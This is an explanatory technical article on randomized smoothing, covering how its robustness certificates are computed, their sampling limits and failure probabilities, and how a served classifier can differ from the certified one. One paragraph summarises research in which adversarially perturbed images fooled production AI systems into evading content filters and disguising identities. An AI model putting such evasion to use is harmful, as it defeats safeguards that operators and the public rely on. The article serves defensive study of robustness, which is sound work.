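# What a randomized smoothing certificate guarantees and how it can mislead

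## How a smoothing certificate is computed

Randomized smoothing is a method for defending classifiers, mostly image classifiers, against small changes that an attacker makes to an input to change its label. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs a trained network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Unlike most defences, this one comes with a proof. The defender can use the share of noisy copies that agree on a label to calculate a distance, and no change to the input shorter than that distance can make another label the most likely one. A randomized smoothing certificate for an input consists of the label, the distance and a small probability that the certificate is false. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the now-standard form of the underlying theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and gave the sampling procedure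 that most certificates use.

### Adversarial perturbations and the case for proofs

These changes are called adversarial perturbations. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described them in deep networks and framed finding one as a minimisation problem. The problem is to find, for an image x and a wrong label, the shortest change r that makes the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They could solve this only approximately, but for every network and every sample they studied, they obtained an altered image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network got wrong. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled every altered picture in one set of photographs an ostrich.

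Random noise does far less harm than perturbations chosen to fool a network. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues brought a small network's accuracy to zero with perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise (random numbers from the bell-shaped normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations that fool a network are rare among all possible changes, so an attacker has to search for them.

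"Shortest" here refers to the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the L2 norm of a perturbation is the straight-line distance between the original and altered points. Perturbations of the same length can spread the change over few or many pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, on the usual 0-to-255 scale, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

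Networks can have this weakness before any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks (the usual design for images) have it even with random weights, given a fixed depth and smooth activation functions. The perturbation needed is of the order of the input's length divided by the square root of its number of values, which for the image above is roughly one part in 388, up to a constant factor. A single step along the gradient, the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, is enough to find it. Larger systems are also vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, perturbed images using only publicly available models and then showed them to production systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds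 of attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade content filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

Most of the many proposed defences have failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial perturbations themselves. Athalye and colleagues substituted a usable gradient and defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. Researchers responded by testing new defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the later defences they examined, nearly all of which had been tested against adaptive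 attacks.

Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on perturbed images, has held up better. But a good test result still means only that the attacks someone tried did not work. As Athalye and colleagues explain, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

Before smoothing, proving robustness meant analysing the network itself. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods, which decide whether a harmful perturbation of a given size exists, had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods, which either prove safety or reach no conclusion, worked on larger networks, but nobody had made them work on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing avoids this analysis because its proof concerns the noise and treats the network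 as a black box.

### The smoothed classifier and the theorem

A smoothing certificate involves two classifiers. The base classifier f is the trained network. Given an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns g(x), the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added to x. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of that noise, and it is the same for every pixel value and every input. If A is f's most likely class under this noise, the top-class probability p_A is the probability that f returns A on a noisy copy of x.

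Anyone can smooth any network, but the result is useful only if f does well on noisy images. Noise at σ = 0.5 is heavy when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and training on clean images does not prepare a network for it. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with noise of the same strength added. Training affects only the size of p_A, and the theorem holds however f was trained.

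In its two-class form the theorem runs as follows. If f returns A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and p_A is greater than one half, then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ whose L2 norm is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

R is the certified radius, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from this distribution falls below z. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding z. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.9987) is about 3, and the values grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. If a network returns A on just over half of the noisy copies, the radius is close to zero, and if it returns A on 97.7% of them, the radius is about twice the noise level.

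With more than two classes there is a sharper formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The two-class form follows from it by treating all the other classes as a single class with probability 1 − p_A. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that this simplification can only make the radius smaller, and that it gives no certificate when p_A is one half or less. Suppose A has probability 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.05. At σ = 0.5 the sharper formula gives a radius of about 0.38, while the two-class form gives none. But the sharper formula requires bounding several probabilities at once from the same sample. Cohen and colleagues chose the simpler form partly because, in their experience, the probability that does not go to A tends to go to one runner-up, in which case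 the two formulas give similar radii.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes two radii that came before this formula. Lecuyer and colleagues first derived a valid but loose radius from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides one person's data. Li and colleagues then obtained a tighter one from information theory. Cohen and colleagues were the first to prove an optimal radius, and their formula is still in use. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), a paper on certificates that take less computation, presents the same closed-form guarantee for Gaussian smoothing.

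### Why the worst base classifier is a linear one

The proof begins with a fixed perturbation δ. Noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x, and noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f returns A on a share p_A of the first cloud. To guarantee that g(x + δ) is still A, we must show that f returns A on more than half of the second cloud. We therefore consider all base classifiers that return A on a share p_A of the first cloud, and find the one that returns A least often on the second.

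The worst classifier assigns the label A to points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the second density to the first at a point z is exp(aδᵀz + b), where a and b do not depend on z and a is positive. The ratio therefore depends only on δᵀz, which measures how far z lies in the direction of δ, and increases with it. This makes the worst classifier linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It returns A on the side away from δ and another class on the far side. This construction applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

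The rest takes place along a single line, since only the coordinate in the direction of δ matters, and along that line the noise is an ordinary bell curve of standard deviation σ. For the region labelled A to contain a share p_A of the first cloud, the boundary has to stand at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by its own length, written ‖δ‖. The share of the shifted cloud still labelled A is then

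Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this exceeds one half as long as the centre has not reached the boundary, that is, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.989 and σ = 0.5 the boundary stands at 1.145. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves at least 90% of the noisy copies with the label A. One of length 1.0 leaves at least 61%, and at 1.145 the guarantee runs out.

This picture also explains why the noise is so much larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a typical draw of noise at σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 194, which is 170 times the radius in the example. But that length is spread over 150,528 directions, and along any single direction, including the attacker's, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

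Salman and colleagues later derived the same radius in another way that is easy to remember. They showed that Φ⁻¹ of the probability of class A changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. In the example, this value starts at 2.29 and has to fall to 0 before g can change its prediction. It can fall by at most 2 per unit, so the input has to move at least 1.145.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the class probabilities alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is some base classifier that has the measured probabilities and for which g changes its answer, though the network at hand may not be one. If f is a two-class linear classifier, R equals the true distance to the boundary. They also construct a one-dimensional f that returns B on an interval around x and A everywhere else, with the interval just narrow enough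 to contain slightly under half of the noisy copies of x. Moving the input away from the middle of the interval only makes B rarer, so g returns A everywhere, yet the certified radius at x can be arbitrarily close to zero. R is therefore a lower limit on how robust g is at x, and can be far below the distance at which g fails.

### The CERTIFY procedure

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, because that would require knowing f's output at every point of the cloud, so one has to sample. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, takes the base classifier, the noise level, the input, two sample sizes and a failure probability α, which caps the chance that sampling error produces a false certificate. They usually drew 100 samples, then 100,000, with α = 0.001.

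1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent label as the guess for class A.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and count how many receive the guessed label. The labels from the first step play no further part.
3. Turn that count into a lower bound on p_A, using a method that puts the bound above the true value with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is greater than one half, return the guessed class together with R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). If the bound is one half or less, abstain.

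CERTIFY guesses the class from a separate sample to avoid selection bias. Using the same votes to pick the leading class and estimate its probability would tend to make the estimate too high, because the class was picked for doing well in those votes. A hundred copies are usually enough for the guess, because f tends to put most of its probability on one class. A wrong guess is more likely to prevent a certificate than to create a false one. A class that is not the most likely has a probability of at most one half, so a correct lower bound on it cannot exceed one half, and CERTIFY abstains.

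For the third step, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method for bounding an unknown probability from a count of successes. If A receives 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound on p_A is the value at which A would receive 99,000 or more votes with probability exactly 0.001. A smaller p_A would make a count that high even less likely. The calculation needs no large-sample approximation because it uses the exact binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent yes-or-no trials.

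Computing one certificate took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on the graphics card they used. A different procedure, PREDICT, answers ordinary queries with far fewer samples. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still list the tens of thousands of network runs per input among the method's main practical obstacles.

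### The running certificate

For example, with an input x and noise level σ = 0.5, A is the most common label f gives the first 100 noisy copies. Of the next 100,000 copies, f labels 99,000 as A, a share of 0.99. At α = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of A is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is about 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145.

The allowance for sampling error is small here. If we knew p_A to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163. With this many samples, the radius depends almost entirely on the share of votes, and the relationship is far from linear, as the same calculation for other counts shows.

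| Votes for A out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Going from 60,000 votes to 90,000 adds about half a unit to the radius, while going from 99,000 to 100,000 adds three quarters of a unit, although only one noisy copy in a hundred has changed its label. Large radii therefore depend on how f behaves on a small fraction of the noisy copies. CERTIFY abstains on a bare majority, because the count has to reach nearly 50,500 before the lower bound passes one half.

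### The ceiling set by the number of samples

The last row of the table shows the largest radius this procedure can certify. When all n votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p for which n agreements have probability α, so pⁿ = α and the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 at σ = 0.5. This limit applies even to a base classifier that returns A on every input, for which the true radius is infinite.

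More samples raise the ceiling, but slowly.

| Samples, all voting for A | Ceiling in multiples of σ | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 2.17 |

Raising the ceiling to 5σ would take about 24 million samples for one input. Accepting a higher failure probability hardly helps, since moving α from 0.001 to 0.01 at 100,000 samples raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 3.9σ. The ceiling affects published results. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label out to a radius of 1.5 for 29% of the test images, and out to 2.0 for none. Part of that drop is due to the sample size rather than the network.

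The other way to get a larger radius is to raise σ, since the ceiling on the radius rises in proportion. But more noise obscures more of the image, so g labels fewer images correctly. In the same ImageNet experiments, its accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. Whoever sets σ has to choose between higher accuracy and larger radii before certifying any input, and that choice applies to every certificate issued for that g.

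At 1.145 the running certificate lies well below its ceiling of 1.9. Written out in full, it reads:

> The smoothed classifier g is built from the base classifier f with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. It satisfies g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ with an L2 norm below 1.145. The procedure that issued this statement has a probability of at most 0.001, over the noise it draws, of issuing a false one.

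## Identifying which classifier the certificate describes

The certificate in the running example mentions both f and g, but its guarantee applies only to g. A deployed system can't run g itself, so it runs either f or a sampling procedure that approximates g. Before applying the certificate to a system's answers, a reader has to find out which of the two produced them.

### The network, the ideal vote and the sampled vote

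The base classifier f labels an image in one pass, and the same image gets the same label every time.

The smoothed classifier g is defined mathematically, but nobody can evaluate it exactly when f is a neural network. Once f and σ are fixed, g(x) still has a definite value (ties aside), and the theorem is about that value, whether or not anyone knows it.

PREDICT is the procedure a system can actually run in place of g. It takes a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so its output is random. The same image may get a label on one run and an abstention on the next.

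### A certified image that the network gets wrong

Suppose x is a 224-by-224 colour photograph of a cat. Let f label every input within a distance of 0.1 from x "dog" and every other input "cat". CERTIFY draws 100,000 noisy copies of x at σ = 0.5, f labels them all "cat", and CERTIFY returns "cat" with the maximum radius of 1.91. The certificate is true, because g returns "cat" everywhere. But f(x) is "dog", so a system that serves f mislabels the photograph even without an attack.

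The sampling misses the error because no noisy copy lands in the ball. To land there, a copy would need noise smaller than 0.1 in magnitude in all 150,528 pixel values. The chance is about 16% for a single value, and the noise values are independent, so the chance for all of them is at most 0.16^150,528, which is a decimal point followed by roughly 120,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. The chance is this small because the image has so many dimensions. A ball of the same radius would catch 16% of the copies in one dimension, 2% in two, and about one in 38 billion in ten.

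The ball can also be large. At this noise level, a typical noisy copy lies 194 away from x, and practically all copies fall between 192 and 196, so the votes come from a thin shell far from the image. Changing every pixel value by a quarter of its full range moves an image by only 97. So f could label every picture within 97 of x "dog", and CERTIFY would still return "cat" with a radius of 1.91.

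Training the network only on noisy images does not close this gap. Cohen and colleagues note that at moderately high noise levels, natural images and their noisy versions barely overlap. The training data therefore includes almost no clean images, so neither training nor certification tests how the network behaves at the clean input x.

The ball can also be centered on a point 0.3 away from x. Then f labels the original photograph correctly and the altered one wrongly, so the altered photograph is an ordinary adversarial example for f. It lies well inside the certified radius, but the certificate does not rule it out because it covers only g.

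If f is a two-class linear classifier, a certificate for g is also a certificate for f. The boundary is flat, so a Gaussian centred on any x off the boundary has more than half its mass on x's side. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that g(x) = f(x) for every such x at every noise level. The argument fails with three classes, even if all the boundaries are flat. For example, suppose the middle class occupies a strip 0.2 wide between the other two, and x lies inside the strip, 0.05 from its right edge. At σ = 0.5, only 16% of the noisy copies of x stay in the strip and 46% fall to its right, so f returns the middle class but g returns the class on the right.

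### What PREDICT returns

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two leading classes. To test whether the lead could be due to chance, it computes the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two classes were equally likely. If that probability is α or less, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 of 100 votes shared between the two classes, or 553 of 1,000.

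Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, a call to PREDICT either abstains or returns g(x). This is weaker than guaranteeing that it returns g(x) with that probability, since a procedure that always abstained would also satisfy it. The α applies to one call, so the chance of at least one error grows with repeated calls.

If the certificate in the running example is true, g returns A for every input within 1.145 of x. When an attacker sends one of those inputs, PREDICT returns A or abstains with probability at least 1 − α. The user therefore relies on two separate random draws, one when CERTIFY issued the certificate and another when PREDICT answered the query. The certificate does not guarantee that PREDICT will return a class, and a perturbation inside the radius may make it abstain.

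### What certifying and predicting cost

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image and 0.15 seconds to predict the label of one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of noisy copies they used, which was 100,100 for certification and 100 for prediction. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, their prediction procedure, PREDICT, labelled 65% of the test images correctly.

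Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that at this rate the 50,000 images often used to test ImageNet classifiers would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them. Newer hardware has not removed the problem, because networks have grown too. Park and colleagues estimate that a single pass over a large colour image takes several milliseconds, and that certifying one input takes hundreds of seconds.

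Researchers now often draw fewer copies. Park and colleagues use 10,000 per input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses 10,000 for a vision transformer (a newer and larger type of image network) and 2,000 for the network design that Cohen and colleagues used, with 50 copies to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. Drawing fewer copies lowers the largest radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 1,950 unanimous votes certify a radius of about 1.35, compared with 1.91 for 100,000.

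The computation needed to answer queries matters more to an operator than the computation needed to certify, because the operator can certify a test set once, offline, but must run PREDICT on every query. With a hundred noisy copies per query, PREDICT takes a hundred times the computation of running the base classifier f once. The operator would use the least computation by publishing certificates for the smoothed classifier g but serving f. The system's ordinary behaviour would not reveal this, since f also labels most images correctly if its training included clean ones.

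Using too few noisy copies is a less obvious shortcut. At α = 0.001, PREDICT needs at least 11 copies to return a label, because ten unanimous votes are not enough to rule out chance at that level. An operator who wants to use five has to drop the test and take the most common label. Under the certificate in the running example, at least 61% of the noisy copies are still labeled A after a perturbation of length 1.0. If the share is only 61% and the other votes all go to one class, a vote among five copies gives the wrong label about 30% of the time, even though the certificate still holds for g.

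### Fast substitutes for the smoothed classifier

Some recent methods avoid repeated sampling by using a third classifier. Park and colleagues train this network, the surrogate, to predict in one pass the share of noisy votes each label would receive for an image. They set a safety margin by comparing its predictions with real samples on a calibration set. If the surrogate's top probability minus this margin exceeds one half, then with a stated probability the surrogate's label equals g(x), and g keeps that label throughout the certified ball. On four image datasets, the method's certified accuracy was at most 0.84 percentage points below that of full sampling.

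Park and colleagues explicitly distinguish the certified classifier, g, from the surrogate that is served, and prove when the two agree. But they prove agreement only at the input the surrogate received, and they assume that this input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. An attacker's altered image doesn't come from that distribution. If x is the clean image and δ is the attacker's change, the proof shows that g gives x + δ the same label as x, but not that the surrogate does. They also allowed a failure probability of 0.25 in the main experiments, both for their method and for the sampling methods they compared it with.

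*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces only the certification step. A test calibrated on a few hundred images approves or rejects each input based on one noisy copy. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it approved 56% of the images, while full smoothing certified 70%. The test cuts the certification step from 1,950 passes to one, but the label still comes from a vote over 50 copies, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. The guarantee also becomes an average over future inputs. On average, at most 5% of all inputs will be ones that the test approves even though an attacker has changed their label, but this gives no assurance about any particular image.

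### When the answer has to match the base model

Smoothing is unsuitable where users need f's own output. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) lists as a limitation that its method certifies the smoothed predictor, so it cannot be used where agreement with the base model is crucial, such as in physics simulations.

Their experiments show how much a smoothed predictor can differ from f. They use predictors that return numbers, which are usually smoothed by averaging f's outputs over the noise. One predictor steers a simulated quadrotor drone towards a goal through either of two gaps between obstacles. Averaging "go left" and "go right" sends the drone straight ahead into an obstacle. In one set of 100 flights, the original controller crashed 36 times, and a smoothed version that averaged after discarding outliers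 crashed 41 times. Figueiredo and colleagues' own version, which smooths each route separately, crashed 10 times. A smoothed predictor can thus be provably stable around an output that f would hardly ever give. A smoothed classifier takes a vote instead of averaging, so it always returns a class that f gives to some of the noisy copies. As the cat example shows, that class may differ from the one f gives to x.

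An operator who only needs the labels of particular clean images to match can run f on each image x and compare the result with the label from CERTIFY, which takes one extra pass per image. Guaranteeing that f is also robust requires a certificate for f itself.

Lipschitz methods certify the same classifier that answers queries. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's class scores can change as its input changes. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain how to build networks with a known L and compute the certificate from a single pass, without sampling. For L2 distances, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2, so with L = 1 and a gap of 0.7, the label cannot change within a distance of about 0.49. Brau and colleagues criticize smoothing because the smoothed classifier g is not an explicit function and its guarantees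 are only probabilistic.

Lipschitz methods have lower certified accuracy than smoothing on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters and certified the correct label for 41.2% of images at a radius of 0.14. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports 56% for ordinary smoothing at that radius, with a much older network design. At a radius of 1.0, *LipNeXt* reached 22.4%, while Cohen and colleagues reached 37% with smoothing in 2019. Lipschitz methods also restrict the choice of network. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing works with any network, which helps explain why people still use it even though its guarantee is indirect.

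### Telling which classifier is certified and which is served

To identify the certified classifier, a reader can check the equation that states the paper's guarantee. For standard smoothing, it should be g(x + δ) = g(x), or have the label that CERTIFY returned in place of g(x). *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) aims to certify g(x + δ) = f(x), where x is network traffic that f correctly labels as malicious. That equation also requires f(x) = g(x), which the smoothing theorem does not guarantee. The same paper describes an attacker who tries to change f's output, so a reader has to check separately that the deployed detector is an approximation of g rather than f itself.

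Neither the letter a paper uses for a classifier nor the word "model" reliably shows whether the classifier is smoothed. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, f can be a single network or a majority vote over noisy copies. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) centres its certificate on "the model's own prediction", by which it means the smoothed g. Readers can tell from the definitions. If the output is defined as a probability or an average over noise, the paper is describing a smoothed predictor.

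A model card (a developer's published description of a model) should state the noise level, the number of noisy copies per query, the failure probability for predictions and what the system does when it abstains. If it lists certified radii but none of these, it describes the certification but not how the deployed system makes predictions. A response time equal to one pass through the network rules out PREDICT. A developer can also measure "clean accuracy" by running f once per image, which does not give the accuracy of g.

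The code that answers queries is the best evidence. The table covers the case where the certificate is true and the input is inside the certified radius, so g returns A.

| What the code does with the input | What it serves | What follows about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs f once, without noise | f | Nothing |
| Runs f on one noisy copy | One random vote | A more than half the time |
| Takes the most common label from a few copies, with no test | An untested vote | Usually A, but near the edge of the radius errors can approach one half |
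| Runs PREDICT | A tested vote | A or an abstention, except with probability at most α |
| Runs a surrogate once | The surrogate | Only what the surrogate's own guarantee adds |

Code that runs PREDICT must also use the same f and σ as CERTIFY. New weights, a compressed copy of the network or different image preprocessing each produce a new f, and so a new g without a certificate. Some code averages f's class probabilities instead of counting its labels. That average can favour a different class, and a certificate calculated from label counts does not cover it.

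## Reading the failure probability

The running certificate ends with a failure probability of 0.001. The network, the image and the noise level are fixed before CERTIFY runs, so the probability is over only the noise it draws. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and a radius that hold for g. In a million runs on the same image at α = 0.001, with fresh noise each time, we should expect no more than about a thousand false certificates.

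### What the 0.001 does not measure

α is not the share of perturbations that cause harm. A true certificate covers every perturbation shorter than the radius, without exception. A false one leaves open how many perturbations change the answer, since a single one is enough to make it false.

α limits the chance that PREDICT returns a label other than g's, not the chance that the label is wrong, because g can be stable and mistaken. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT with 10,000 noisy copies per image. For 30% of the test images, it returned g's label and that label was wrong. It returned a different label from g's on a share of images that rounded to zero.

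The chance that an attack succeeds is also different from the failure probability. If the certificate is true, no perturbation shorter than R changes g's answer, however many the attacker tries. If the attacker can use longer perturbations, or the operator serves f instead of g, the outcome depends on factors that CERTIFY does not measure.

α is also easy to confuse with "probabilistic robustness". This term usually describes a classifier that keeps its label under most perturbations, for example under 99.9% of those drawn at random from a ball around the input. Here the probability is over perturbations, and an attacker does not draw perturbations at random. Suppose f is a two-class linear classifier on 224-by-224 colour images, and x lies 0.1 from the boundary. A perturbation of length 1.0 in a random direction crosses the boundary with a probability below one in 10³⁰⁰, so f is probabilistically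 robust at x by almost any standard. An attacker who pushes straight towards the boundary needs a length of only 0.1. CERTIFY at σ = 0.5 would typically return a radius of about 0.09 for this input, which reflects the attacker's position correctly.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

CERTIFY uses α = 0.001 only when it converts the vote count into a lower bound on p_A. The bound is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability exactly α. It can therefore exceed the true p_A only if a count at least that high has probability below α under the true p_A. The counts that meet this condition form the upper tail of the distribution, so their total probability is at most α.

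The failure probability is at most α and usually smaller, so the bound is stricter than it has to be. Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that n samples can produce only n + 1 different counts, and therefore only n + 1 different bounds. The failure probability can equal α for at most that many values of p_A and is smaller everywhere else. In his example, with two samples and α = 0.05, the bounds for zero, one and two votes are 0, 0.025 and 0.224. If the true probability is 0.1, the bound exceeds it only when both samples vote for the class, which happens 1% of the time. The bound never exceeds a true probability above 0.224.

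With 100,000 samples and about 99% of the votes for the top class, the actual chance of an overstated bound is between roughly 0.0009 and 0.001, close to the nominal 0.001. The gap matters when p_A is very close to 1. If p_A is above 0.99993, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound below p_A, so the bound is never overstated and the certified radius is always smaller than the one p_A itself would give.

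Voráček removes the slack with a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 after the count is in. For a count of k votes, the randomized bound is the smallest p that satisfies

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) ≥ α.

W = 1 gives the ordinary bound, W = 0 gives the ordinary bound for one more vote, and other values of W give bounds in between. He proves that this version fails with probability exactly α whatever p_A is, and that every other valid interval is more conservative.

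The change adds less than 0.0002 to the radius of the running certificate, but it can add much more when the vote is unanimous. W = 0.5 raises the ceiling from 1.91 to 1.92, and W = 0.01 raises it to 2.04. If W is 0.001 or less, the formula rules out every p_A below 1, so the certified radius is infinite. These infinite radii account for the failures when p_A is almost 1, because the bound must still fail exactly one time in a thousand.

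Statisticians have argued about such intervals since Stevens proposed them in 1950. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (Kabaila, 2013) gives two standard objections: two scientists with the same count will report different intervals, and the difference comes from a number unrelated to the problem. The first objection is weaker for smoothing because two runs of CERTIFY already differ. For the running image, the certified radius varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.006, about thirty times the most W can add. Near the ceiling, though, W alone can add a tenth or more, and a developer could redraw it until it was small. Kabaila suggests that a reputable website could issue the random numbers and keep a permanent public list of them. He also discusses Korn's method, which derives the number from the order in which the votes arrived, so anyone with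 the full record of votes can reproduce the interval.

### What α says about one computed certificate

Before CERTIFY runs, the chance that it will issue a false certificate is at most 0.001. Once it has issued a certificate, that certificate is either true or false, and 0.001 is not the probability that it is false. Voráček notes that confidence intervals give no guarantee about an individual estimate after it has been made. The usual interpretation, as Kabaila describes it, is that the stated proportion of intervals will contain the true value over many independent repetitions.

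A linear base classifier shows the difference, because g's true radius is then exactly σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Suppose the true radius is just under 1.145. About one run in a thousand produces 99,000 votes or more and certifies a radius of at least 1.145. Every such certificate is false, while the other 999 runs issue true ones. If p_A is instead exactly 0.99, the true radius is 1.163. About half of all runs then produce 99,000 votes or more, and nearly all of their certificates are true.

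The vote count is the same in both cases. To assign a probability to the running certificate itself, we would need to know how often each kind of image occurs, and CERTIFY makes no assumption about that.

### Overstated bounds and adversarial examples

Strictly, α limits the chance that the lower bound exceeds the true p_A. The certificate can still be true when the bound is too high, because the formula for R assumes the worst base classifier and the actual one is usually better. Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example is the extreme case. The certified radius there can be close to zero, but g returns A everywhere, so the certificate would be true however much sampling error inflated the radius.

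If a certificate is false, g returns something other than A at some point within the radius. That point need not be an adversarial image, because the ball around x includes points with pixel values below 0 or above 1, and g may change its answer only at such points. The certificate can also be false with no perturbation at all, if the first 100 votes picked the wrong class and g does not return A even at x.

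### Certifying many images

The failure probability of 0.001 applies to each run of CERTIFY, so false certificates accumulate. A developer who certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001 should allow for up to ten false certificates on average. The expected number is lower if, as is usual, most runs have a failure probability below α. If every run failed with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate would be above 99.99%.

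The ten false certificates are also out of all the runs, including those that abstained or returned a small radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label to a radius of 1.5 for 8% of the 10,000 test images, or about 800. If all ten false certificates were among those 800, more than 1% of the 800 would be false, even though α is 0.1%.

To make a statement about all 10,000 certificates at once, the developer can divide α by 10,000. Each run then fails with probability at most one in ten million. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, 0.001, whether or not the runs are independent. The same 99,000 votes then certify a radius of 1.133, down from 1.145. The ceiling on the radius falls from 1.9 to 1.8, so images with nearly unanimous votes lose the most. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses this correction when it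 calibrates its test with heavy sampling, dividing its failure probability by the number of calibration images.

A developer who reports only a summary figure does not need every certificate to be true. Cohen and colleagues prove a correction for this case. Let Y/m be the reported share of m test images that CERTIFY labelled correctly and certified to radius r. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true share for those images is at least

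(1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the paper reports a certified accuracy of 43% at a radius of 0.5. With α and ρ both at 0.001, the formula gives a lower bound of 42.8%. For ImageNet, the same correction reduces a reported 46% to 45.0%. The paper leaves the correction out of its main results because it is so small. The correction accounts only for false certificates, not for the error from testing on a small sample of 500 ImageNet images.

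### Reruns and early stopping

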